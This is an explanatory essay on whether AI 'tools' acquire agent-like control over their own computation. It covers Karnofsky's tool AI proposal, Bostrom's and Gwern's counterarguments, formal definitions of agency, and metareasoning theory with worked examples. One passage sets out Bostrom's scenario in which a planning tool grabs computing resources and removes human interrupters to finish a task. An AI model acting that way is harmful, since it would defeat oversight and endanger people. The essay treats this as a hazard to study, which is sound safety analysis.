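# Agency over internal computation in AI tools

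## Tool AI, agent AI and the argument about internal computation

A tool AI, such as a route planner or search engine, computes an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. An agent AI, such as a self-driving car or automated trading program, selects actions toward a goal and carries them out itself. The distinction matters in AI safety because many people have hoped that very capable systems would be far less dangerous if they only gave advice.

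Much of the criticism of that hope is that people may follow bad advice, or may tire of approving every step and let the machine act. A less familiar criticism concerns how a tool works out its advice. A hard question allows more possible computations than any computer can run, so something has to choose among them. Critics argue that a system gives better answers when it makes this choice itself, and that choosing computations takes much the same skill as choosing actions. They conclude that competition between developers will put agent-like machinery inside products that everyone calls tools.

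### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky set the terms of the debate in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking GiveWell about the institute, a small non-profit that worked on the risks of smarter-than-human AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend it. One of his objections was that the institute seemed to take for granted that advanced AI would be an agent.

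His example of the alternative was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change a setting to get another. Karnofsky saw no single quantity that the program was trying to maximize, so he saw no reason for it to trick anybody.

Karnofsky then described each kind of system as a pair of instructions. Both start by finding the action A that scores highest on some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarizes this calculation for the user, including what A is, what intermediate results it would probably have, and which other actions also score well. An agent instead executes A. Programmers who can separate the two steps can build either a tool or an agent, and he thought they could do this with most or all modern software. For example,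 IBM's Watson, which competed on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence comes down to considering possible actions and scoring them, which a program can do before it executes anything.

On this definition, a tool and an agent differ only in step two, however powerful step one is.

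Karnofsky had sketched step one in more detail a year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a donor to the institute. The program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) turns the user's request into a scoring function. It then predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, scores each outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. When Karnofsky asked which part of this worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function.

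Tallinn had already asked anyone designing a supposedly safe question-answerer to consider how it would handle an extremely hard question, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). Powerful parts inside the machine would work toward an answer, and Tallinn wanted to know what mechanism guaranteed that their work had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied that this was a reasonable question for someone who worried that their system was unsafe, a worry he evidently did not share.

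His 2012 post did outline an answer, though. The tool takes its data set as fixed, perhaps with a short list of approved ways to look things up. If more data would help, it prints a proposal to collect some, and people can stop reviewing particular kinds of proposal once they have seen that those kinds work as intended. Self-improvement could also stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool.

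### What happens inside step one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had raised the problem of internal computation several years earlier. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagined someone proposing an AI with no goals that would just answer questions. He replied that such a system "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it would have to plan what to learn, choose efficient ways of solving problems, and find an answer in the enormous space of possible responses. In the part of his post reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky called this passage vague and complained that it left out the evidence of ordinary software, which seemed to him to show that powerful optimization can run in tool mode.

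Yudkowsky noted in his 2012 reply that much ordinary software acts without anyone's approval. For example, a computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission. He also noted that Google Maps does not check every possible route. No planner could do so for longer trips, since a trip with thirty junctions and two ways onward at each already has more than a billion possible routes.

Yudkowsky wrote that if he were designing such a program, he would start with A* search, a standard planning method. A* keeps a list of partly built routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of *g* + *h*, where *g* is the length of the route so far and *h* is an estimate of the remaining distance, such as the straight-line distance. If *h* never overestimates the remaining distance, the first complete route to reach the top of the list is a shortest one. When this takes too long, an engineer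 can switch to weighted A*, which ranks routes by *g* + *w* × *h*, with *w* greater than 1. This favors routes that seem closer to the destination, so the search usually finishes sooner, but the route it returns may be up to *w* times as long as the shortest. Two planners with the same map and the same standard for a good route can therefore return different routes because they search differently.

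Yudkowsky's harder case was the Rubik's Cube. Counting the moves in a proposed solution is trivial, but finding short solutions is hard. By his account, it took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a computer method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Researchers did this by studying the structure of the puzzle, inventing a different procedure and running it on a cluster of machines, not by running the ordinary human planning process faster. A planning tool meant to outdo them would likewise need to do original research in computer science and write its own code.

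The 2011 loop shows none of this. It generates an action, scores it, and moves on to the next. Yudkowsky identified four parts of that design whose workings nobody had specified: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, choosing a plan without trying every one, and explaining the plan to the user. The argument about internal computation comes mostly from the third.

The fourth part led to a different objection, which is easily confused with this one. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) pointed out that people judging a complicated plan depend almost entirely on the tool's summary of it. If the standard for summaries is badly chosen, the top-ranked plan might be one that would kill everyone but is described as curing everyone. That worry would remain even if the tool found its plans by Karnofsky's exhaustive loop. Accurate summaries would also leave open the question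 of what the machine does while it is still working on the answer.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered software whose programmer specifies only a formal criterion of success and leaves the machine to find a solution. If its search methods are sophisticated enough, they may include ways of managing the search itself. The software would then begin by planning its own work, including where to look first, which techniques to try, what information to collect and how to divide up its computing power. At this point, Bostrom wrote, the machine may begin to seem "less like a mere tool and more like an agent". The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes this passage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

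The plan for the search has to meet its own criterion, such as a high enough probability of finding a solution in the allotted time. More computing power raises that probability, and so does the absence of anyone who might interrupt. Bostrom feared that sufficiently capable software would find and carry out a plan that starts by acquiring more computing resources and removing potential interrupters, including humans, even if the user had asked only for a solution to a technical problem. He concluded that if tools need internal search this powerful, it would be better to build an agent openly, because the programmers could then see more easily which criteria determine its output.

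### Gwern's levels of action

Bostrom described a hazard. Gwern added the claim that such systems perform better, which is a reason to expect developers to build them despite the hazard.

Gwern's case is partly economic and partly about intelligence. Requiring a person to approve each action slows a system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can't more than double the system's overall speed. Gwern also holds that agency makes a system better at answering questions, even when people want only answers from it. He offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool because it can restrict itself to communicating. He sorts the useful kinds of action by where they take place.

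- **Within a computation.** A neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, what to look up in an external memory, and how long to keep working. Designers who let a network set its own running time also have to charge it for each extra step, because a network trained only to reduce error would spend as long as possible on every problem.
- **In training.** Here the choices include how far to adjust each of the network's parameters after an error, and which examples from the existing data to study next.
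- **In data selection.** A system can ask for new examples, and pick the ones it would learn most from. Gwern cites a survey by Burr Settles for a toy problem in which this cuts the number of examples needed for an error rate ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, and ignoring constant factors, that is about ten examples where random ones would run to a thousand.
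- **In network design.** Engineers usually decide by hand how many layers a network has and how they connect. A program can search over these options too.
- **In the environment.** A system can run experiments or simply act and see what happens. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional strength to superhuman, by way of positions that the human records never contained.

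Gwern grants that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. He still expects their advantages to outweigh these drawbacks, and by a growing margin as tasks get harder.

Gwern denies that there is a firm line between an algorithm and its surroundings, although only the last item on the list obviously involves the outside world. He describes many layers from the core of the algorithm to the furthest part of its environment, and argues that the more layers it can model and control, the more it can do. On his reading, even Google Maps counts as an agent if we include the drivers who follow its directions.

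### The argument in five premises

The *object level* is the problem a system is solving. The *metalevel* is the choice of which computations to run on that problem, including when to stop, and *metareasoning* is reasoning about that choice. For a route planner, "take the coast road" is an object-level option. Its metalevel options include "extend this half-built route next" and "stop and print the best route so far".

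Karnofsky's loop has almost no metalevel, because it examines everything and stops when it runs out. Weighted A* has one, but the engineers settled it beforehand when they wrote down the formula and picked a value for *w*. A planner that picked its own *w* for each trip, or gave up A* for some better method that it had devised, would be making metalevel decisions itself. The argument is about what follows when those decisions pass from the engineers to the system:

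1. Computation is scarce, and the best use of it depends on the input.
2. A system that chooses its computations therefore beats a system that runs a fixed set of them.
3. Choosing computations well takes the same machinery as choosing actions well.
4. Competition selects the better performer, so systems built as tools acquire that machinery.
5. The machinery does not stay confined to computation.

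These premises can fail separately, with different consequences. Premise 1 does not hold for a problem small enough to solve exhaustively. Premise 2 would fail if engineers could find a fixed procedure that did as well on every input, or if deciding what to compute took as much time as it saved. Premise 3 would fail if a simple formula or lookup table could allocate computation as well as anything that plans and pursues goals. In that case, tools might control all of their own computation without containing anything much like an agent.

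Premise 4 concerns markets and institutions as much as machines. Tallinn anticipated it in 2011, suggesting that groups with rival systems would feel enormous pressure to make their predictions stronger and to cut the time the machine spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but doubted that it mattered much, because he thought the first reckless group to switch on such a system would probably win outright. Eric Drexler disputes the premise more directly. According to Gwern's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler accepts that agency has benefits but argues that narrow tools will still win out economically.

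Most of the danger in Bostrom's scenario comes from premise 5. The first four premises alone imply only that good tools will be agent-like internally and will use their computing power well to answer whatever question someone asks them. Karnofsky's fixed data set and preset stopping points are attempts to make premise 5 false by design. When Tallinn asked about P and NP, he was in effect asking whether such a design would still work once the problem got hard enough.

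## What makes control over computation a kind of agency

Premise 3 is that choosing computations well takes the same machinery as choosing actions well. A route planner that picks which partial route to extend next is choosing among options that each take time, so it acts in a minimal sense. But a thermostat also acts in that sense without causing concern, so the premise needs a notion of agency that can apply inside a program without applying to almost everything.

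### The controller inside a search

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to a paper on optimizers that arise inside trained networks. He thought people were using "optimization" for two different things. *Selection* tries out options and outputs the best. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes and scores candidate solutions, then returns one. Bad candidates do no harm because only the final output matters. *Control* steers along a single path on which every choice counts. A heat-seeking missile flies once, and each correction affects where it ends up and which corrections are still possible.

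Karnofsky's loop is pure selection, since it scores every action and reports the top one. Demski points out that a more efficient search has a controller inside it, because something has to choose which option to evaluate next, and each evaluation uses processing time that the search can't get back. The controller also has its own target, which is to quickly find whatever the search as a whole is looking for.

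A* fits both descriptions. It selects among complete routes, and it can reject a route without anyone driving it. It also controls which routes it extends. If it spends the first second extending routes into a dead-end valley, it has one second less to explore others.

How much control a search needs depends on the resources each evaluation uses. If evaluations use none, the program can check every option and needs no controller. If they require infinite resources, it can't compare options and has to choose a good one on its first try. Hard questions fall in between. When evaluations use enough resources, Demski thinks it may even be worth running a second search, inside a model of how the scores vary, to plan which tests would reveal the most.

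A controller can also contain a search. A chess program is a controller because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses its moves by search. A strong program can therefore be a controller containing a search, which itself contains a controller.

Demski ended up unsure whether he had distinguished two types of system or only two ways of analyzing systems. Judging a search by the one answer it finally gives already treats it as a controller. This doubt does little to weaken premise 3, which needs only the claim that we can analyze the choice of the next computation as control. A more serious limit is that Demski's controllers range from thermostats to chess programs, so finding a controller inside a search doesn't establish how sophisticated that controller is.

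### Searching a map and searching the world

John Wentworth proposed a different distinction in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, based on whether the options are in a model or in the world. Google Maps' pathfinder searches a model, while a thermostat or a missile works directly on the world.

His toy problem is to find the heaviest rock in a pile that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. One way is to use a balance, discarding any rock heavier than the reference, then comparing the rest two at a time and keeping the heavier one. Another is to weigh every rock, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, make the same comparisons on the numbers, and fetch the winning rock. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the spreadsheet takes more work to set up and can be used to answer many later questions, while the balance doesn't depend on anyone having recorded the masses correctly.

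Much of the appeal of tool AI is that it searches a map. The controller inside the search, however, chooses among operations of a physical computer. When it picks one, the processor runs it, which takes time and electricity and overwrites memory. A commenter on Wentworth's post doubted his distinction because maps are themselves part of the territory. That seems a weak objection to the rock example, since hauling rocks and reading cells are different jobs. But it describes internal control well, because the controller acts on the territory even when the search it serves stays in a map. The part of the territory it acts on is very small, and premise 5 is about whether it stays small.

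### Two formal definitions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we attribute beliefs and desires to a thing when this helps us predict it. They compare two kinds of explanation for a record of a system's inputs and outputs. A *device* explanation states directly which outputs follow which inputs. An *agent* explanation states a goal and works out which outputs would serve it, allowing for some rate of mistakes. Let *D* be the probability of the observed outputs averaged over the device explanations, and *G* the same average over the agent explanations. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

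P(agent | behavior) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Device explanations could use only the last move and the contents of the next cell. Agent explanations had four possible goals, one per balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was overwhelmingly more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was roughly 940 times as probable. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum 36, so inefficient pursuit of a goal still counts as agency. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids like this one.

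On this definition, a system can be an agent without planning. For example, AlphaGo's policy network can choose a move from the current position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how probable the observer considers each explanation at the start. In the most general version, shorter programs start out more probable. But a device explanation can always take the form "compute the best action for this goal and output it", so the advantage of explaining behavior by a goal can never exceed the length of that planning program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also making explanations less probable if they take longer to compute, but they then have to add a penalty on goals to stop everything from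 looking like an agent.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this approach. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behavior is already too short for a goal to summarize. And a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly will block the water as well as anything designed to do so. They therefore look at what a system *would* do if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same in a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

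The main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares, starting in the middle. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so the mouse goes right. Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. If the mouse switches to going left, it has adapted. In a second experiment, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, so the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to where the cheese is. Roughly, a system decides *for the sake of* an outcome if it adapts in the first experiment and stops adapting in the second.

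The two definitions classify AlphaGo's policy network differently. Its weights are fixed after training, so if a new rule gave victory to the player with less territory, the network would still play for more. Kenton and colleagues would count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen network it produces.

In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey objected that someone has to decide what counts as a policy before running the test, and asked whether a spinal reflex is one. A co-author replied that a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The co-author suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them. Premise 3 depends on this category because it concerns what ends up inside the system, and if only the engineers adapt, the machinery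 is still outside it.

### Five hard cases

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case of agency because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does. The thermostat fails the test in *Discovering Agents* because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if an electrician rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together would pass.

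A* is a similar case when considered as a controller of its own computation. It can be described by a rule, "extend the route with the lowest *g* + *h*", or by a goal, "reach a shortest route in few extensions", and both descriptions are short. Suppose the map data for one region moves to a distant server, so that extending a route there takes a thousand times as long. An engineer would notice the delay and change the program, but A* has no way to respond to it and will extend the same routes in the same order.

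When a bridge closes and someone updates the map, the planner also prints a different route, but this apparent adaptation fails the second check. The planner would change the route in the same way even if every driver ignored the display. It minimizes travel time in its model, regardless of travel time on the road. I think this is the sound part of Karnofsky's claim that Google Maps has no reason to trick anybody.

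An adaptive numerical integrator controls its own computation more visibly. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions that adaptive methods do better at numerical integration, and describes a related program, a differential equation solver, as "a kind of agent". A simple integrator finds the area under a curve by estimating each interval's area twice, once coarsely and once finely, and treating the difference as a sign of error. It splits the interval with the largest difference, and repeats until the differences add up to less than some tolerance. If the curve is flat apart from one narrow spike, and the first samples don't miss the spike, ten halvings around it make the grid there about a thousand times finer, while an even grid that fine would need about a thousand intervals.

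The gain is real, but the mechanism is simple. The integrator responds to whatever error it measures, as a thermostat does, and would keep splitting intervals even if that made the estimates worse. If premise 3 means that choosing computations well *always* takes planning, the integrator is a counterexample.

A chess engine that manages its clock has to control both the game and its own thinking, because time spent on one move is not available for the next, and running out of time loses the game. A crude engine might give each move a fixed share of the remaining time, which is a simple reaction like a thermostat's. A better one would estimate how much more thought is likely to improve the move, and play at once when the choice is obvious. If it kept revising those estimates during play, it could pass the test in *Discovering Agents*, because on a faster computer it would learn to spend less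 time on each move, and if extra thought stopped improving its moves, it would stop using the extra time. We could also predict its pauses better by assuming it is trying to win than by using any short list of reactions. This is agency over computation in a strong sense, though it serves a goal within a game, and the engine may model only the board and the clock.

The fifth case is Google Maps, which Karnofsky offered as a model tool and Gwern calls a "secret agent". Gwern argues that the service is in fact trying to maximize its traffic and advertising revenue. He says Google is doubtless running constant A/B tests, in which it shows different versions to different users and keeps whichever does better. Users' phones also report on road conditions that the service's directions have helped to create. He concludes that the product has evolved into an agent with a hidden reward function, although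 its designers meant it to be a tool. He offers no evidence about the tests, but he is very likely right about them.

Karnofsky is talking about the pathfinder alone, while Gwern also includes Google's engineers, its tests and millions of drivers. That larger system could well pass a test for agency that the pathfinder fails. If people used the app more after scenic drives, Google's tests would favor versions that offered them.

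*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such disputes have no neutral answer. Before calling anything an agent, an observer has to choose where its boundary lies, which variables could be causing its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. The disagreement matters less once someone has fixed a boundary and a candidate goal, because an experiment could then settle whether that system would adapt to achieve that goal.

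Gwern's secret agent doesn't support premise 3, because its agency comes from the business around the pathfinder and doesn't depend on how the pathfinder searches. Karnofsky's exhaustive loop would become part of the same larger agent if Google put it in the same app.

The boundary can be unclear when a system's model is learned from data about the system's own effects. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not the actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. They point out that developers would commonly build such a model from records of past users. If people began to respond to recommendations differently, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The recommender could then be adapting to its influence on people even though it only consults a model. A route planner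 could be in the same position if it learned to predict traffic from data on drivers who were following its directions.

### Four questions to ask of any system

A verdict of "agent" or "not an agent" hides most of what matters for the argument. It is more useful to ask what a system's target is, what its model covers, how far ahead it looks, and what it can change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds the second of these into its definition of agency, which requires a system to be able to represent how actions lead to outcomes. Thermostats lack any such representation. The answers for the five cases look like this:

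| System | Target | What its model covers | How far ahead it looks | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room near the set temperature | Nothing | Not at all | The heater |
| A* planner | A shortest route, found quickly | The road map | To the destination, but not over its own computation | Its list of partial routes, and the display |
| Adaptive integrator | Error below a tolerance | Estimated error in each interval | Not at all | Its grid |
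| Chess engine with a clock | Winning the game | The board and the clock | Some moves ahead, and the rest of the game when budgeting time | Its moves and its thinking time |
| Google Maps with its company and users | Usage and revenue, on Gwern's account | Roads, traffic and users' responses | As far as the company plans and tests | Directions, and through them traffic |

The answers can differ. A planner like A* could pick its next extension with a neural network trained to finish searches quickly, instead of a formula, and still stop only when it has proved that its route is the shortest. This planner is an agent about its own computation under the definition in *Agents and Devices*, for the same reason that AlphaGo's policy network is an agent about Go. The network's weights make a very long description, while "find the shortest route soon" is short and predicts which routes the planner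 will extend.

The same behavior is not evidence that the planner has a goal about the world. If its goal were to keep cars off the coast road, we would expect it to print other routes even when the coast road was shortest, and it never does.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores behavior by how much better a stated goal predicts it than chance does. A mouse choosing between two directions scores 0.19 if it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum for such a choice, if it always does. The paper also proves that a system scores zero on any goal it cannot affect.

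If there is only one shortest route, our planner prints it regardless of its search order. The order can change how long the user waits, how much electricity the computer uses and what is in its memory. The planner's choices of what to compute score zero on any goal that doesn't depend on these things, including every goal about the roads people drive on.

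## The value of computation: the formal case for letting a system choose

Letting a planner control its own search makes sense only if better choices of what to compute are worth more than the effort of making them. Researchers have been able to calculate this since the 1960s, when they applied a theory of what information is worth to a decision-maker to the results of computations.

### What a computation is worth

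In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard published a theory of the value of information. Information is worth however much it improves the expected result of a decision, so a report that couldn't change the decision is worth nothing. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson applied the theory to analysis and computation in 1968, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea that year to control a chess program's search. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation.

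*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies the idea to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. Untreated respiratory failure may lead to cardiac arrest, but putting her on a ventilator when she doesn't have it exposes her to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The ventilator is the better choice only if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold, and a computer needs time to work out that probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables.

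The program keeps an upper and a lower bound on the probability, and in a typical run the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. Once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, more computing can't change the decision. Stopping earlier may be better because the patient is waiting. Horvitz and colleagues define the *expected value of computation* as the expected gain in the value of the decision minus the added loss from delay. The program acts once no further amount of computing has a positive value. In sample runs, its estimate could cross the threshold well before it finished the calculation.

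In some cases there is a formula for when to stop. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider an answer whose value after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*kt*), so that each second helps less than the one before. If delay costs *c* per second, the best time to stop is:

*t*\* = ln(*k*/*c*) / *k*

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the program should compute for about 9.2 seconds. If the situation becomes twice as urgent, it should stop after only 2.2 seconds, and if *c* is as large as *k*, it should answer at once. So even when the program and the problem stay the same, the right amount of computation depends on the circumstances, as premise 1 requires.

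Choosing individual steps is harder than choosing a stopping time. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a program for the board game Othello that estimated the value of each possible search step and took the most valuable first. It soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the result, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

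To keep the estimates easy to compute, Russell and Wefald valued each step as if it were the last one the program would take. They also showed that this assumption is wrong in general. Their 1991 definition of the *value of computation* drops the assumption. It defines the value as the expected improvement in the final decision from running a computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the utility lost by doing all the computing involved.

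### The metalevel decision problem

Hay and colleagues turned this definition into a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The state is the list of results so far. In each state the program can either run another computation, at a cost of *c*, or stop and take the option that now looks best. The expected payoff of a policy is then:

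*V* = E[ max*ᵢ* *μᵢ*(*S_N*) − *cN* ]

Here *N* is the number of computations the program runs before it stops, *S_N* is the list of results at that point, and *μᵢ*(*S_N*) is the expected utility of option *i* given those results. *N* isn't fixed in advance, because the results may affect when the program stops.

Running a fixed set of computations is also a policy in this model, one that doesn't use earlier results to choose later computations. The best policy therefore can't do worse than the best fixed set. This weak form of premise 2 follows from the definitions, but it leaves open how much better the best policy does and whether anyone can find it.

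Hay and colleagues also prove a limit on how much computing can be worthwhile. The *value of perfect information* (VPI) is how much the decision would improve, on average, if someone revealed the truth for free. For the best policy:

E[*N*] ≤ VPI / *c*

The program could always stop at once, so under the best policy the expected improvement in the decision must be at least *c* × E[*N*], the average total deducted for computing. That improvement can't exceed the value of perfect information, so E[*N*], the expected number of computations, is at most that value divided by *c*. Halving *c* doubles this limit, but the limit is finite for any fixed positive *c*, which matters for whether such a system has a reason to seek more computing power.

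### A worked example

Suppose a program has to choose between two options. One is worth 0.5 for certain. The other is worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and at the start every probability of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The program can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes. Each simulation succeeds with the same unknown probability as the option itself and subtracts 0.01 from the program's total.

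After *s* successes and *f* failures, the expected probability of success is (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). It starts at 1/2, so the options are tied. One success raises it to 2/3. One failure lowers it to 1/3, and the program would then take the certain option, which pays 0.5. The expected payoff after one simulation is therefore ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.583. This is a gain of 0.083 before the simulation's cost, so the simulation is clearly worth running.

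Now suppose that the first simulation succeeds. A second success would raise the estimate from 2/3 to 3/4, and a failure would return it to 1/2. Neither result would make the certain option strictly better, so the second simulation is worth nothing on its own. A *one-step policy*, which the literature calls the myopic policy, computes further only if a single extra step is worthwhile on its own, so it stops here with an expected payoff of 0.667.

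The program would do better to go on. If the second simulation fails, the options are tied again, and a third simulation is then worth having. Half the time it raises the estimate to 0.6, and otherwise the program takes the certain 0.5, for an average of 0.55. So the program can simulate again, and then once more only if that simulation fails. From the state after one success, this plan is worth:

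2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × (0.55 − 0.01) − 0.01 = 0.670

This is slightly better than 0.667. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step policy can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it would run another computation, the best policy would too. It stops too early when changing the decision would take two or more results together.

Hay and colleagues also use the one-step policy to prove that at most 22 simulations are ever worth running. After *n* simulations, the next one is worth at most 0.25 / (*n* + 3) on its own. This limit is 0.083 at the start and falls to 0.01 when *n* reaches 22. From then on, the one-step policy stops whatever the results have been. They show that if the one-step policy would stop in every state the program could still reach, the best policy stops too.

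In practice the best policy uses far fewer. It runs between two and five, with an average of 2.8. Knowing the probability of success exactly would raise the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.625, an improvement of only 0.125, so the average couldn't be more than 12.5. (Hay and colleagues define perfect information as knowing whether the option will in fact succeed. That is worth 0.25 here, and gives a looser limit of 25.)

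| Policy | Number of simulations | Expected payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at once | 0 | 0.500 |
| One-step policy | 1 | 0.573 |
| Always run one | 1 | 0.573 |
| Always run three | 3 | 0.570 |
| Best policy | 2 to 5 | 0.577 |

Most of the benefit comes from running any simulations at all. The best policy beats the best fixed number of simulations by about 0.003, roughly a third of the penalty for running one simulation. Premise 2 is true in this example, but an engineer who hard-coded one simulation would lose very little.

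A small change to the problem removes the upper limit on the number of simulations. Suppose the probability of success is either 1/3 or 2/3, and both are equally likely. Each success doubles the odds in favor of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so the odds depend only on how far successes are ahead of failures. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, it is best to continue whenever the two counts differ by no more than one. When they are tied, there is a 4/9 chance that the next two simulations restore the tie. (Hay and colleagues give the chance as 1/3, apparently a slip that doesn't affect their argument.) The program could therefore run for any length of time, although very long runs are very unlikely. The total penalty could even exceed the value of the whole decision, because past penalties can't be recovered and continuing still looks worthwhile.

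### Which option to examine next

When several options are uncertain, the program also has to choose which one to simulate. Go programs of the time often used UCT, a rule derived from the *bandit problem*, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model, because a gambler loses money by trying a bad machine, while simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit rules therefore avoid unpromising options too much, and they don't specify when to stop simulating.

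To test this, Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program. The modified program estimated the value of information when choosing which first move to simulate, stopped early when no simulation seemed worth running, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. On a 9×9 board, it won 64% of games against the UCT version when each had 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was greatest with a moderate number of simulations. With too few, stopping early led to bad moves, and with a great many, the saved simulations added little. UCT also uses earlier results to choose its simulations, so the experiment compares two ways of controlling computation and doesn't measure the benefit of having control.

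The bandit problem has a simple solution when the machines are independent and the gambler discounts future winnings at a constant rate. The gambler gives each machine a score, called a Gittins index, based only on that machine's own record, and plays the one with the highest score. If a similar method worked for computations, a program could manage its computation by scoring each option separately.

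Hay and colleagues show by example that no such index exists in general. Option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case. Option C has a known value. The program can check exactly what A or B is worth, and each check subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. If C is worth 0, the program should check A first, for an expected payoff of 1.05 rather than 1.01. If C is worth 1, it should check B first, for 1.20 rather than 1.14. Finding out that B is worth only 0.25 is more useful in the second case because the program can fall back on C. Separate scores for A and B could not produce this change in order, since A and B are the same in both cases.

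This gives premise 3 some support, since choosing computations perfectly requires considering the whole problem. In these two cases, though, the wrong order loses at most 0.06, so a program that used an index would still do fairly well.

### The cost of choosing

The payoff formula includes a penalty for each computation but none for deciding which one to run. Horvitz and Breese point out that this decision takes time away from solving the problem. To finish as soon as possible, a program should plan its solution until another second of planning would save only one second of solving. Finding that point also takes time. If the curve relating planning time to solving time is simple enough, a formula gives the answer almost immediately, so Horvitz and Breese treat the time needed to find it as a small constant.

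The general case is much worse. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) consider machines that have to plan while the world changes around them, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At every moment the rover can either improve its plan or carry out the next step of its current one. Lin and colleagues prove that making this choice optimally is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself. That increase, which computer scientists usually consider modest, defeats the purpose here because the rover would also have to decide how much time to spend on metareasoning, and that decision would itself take time, and so on without end. Their method of setting up the metareasoning problem may also require running the planner until it finishes, by which time the rover already has its plan.

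The small example above avoids these difficulties because the limit of 22 simulations leaves only 276 combinations of successes and failures to consider. For larger problems, Lin and colleagues return to the one-step assumption and repeat the estimate at every step, which gives the rover further chances to think. They report that their methods do best when there is a lot to gain from metareasoning. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent work has likewise relied on one-step or other approximate solutions, or on problems with few possible states.

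Hay and colleagues propose a compromise, the *blinkered* policy, which considers any number of future computations, but only about one option at a time. It would be exactly right in the worked example, because only one option is uncertain. In their simulations with 25 uncertain options, it clearly beat both the one-step policy and bandit rules. However, it requires each computation to bear on a single option, and in planning one discovery often affects many possible plans.

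### The best program for a machine

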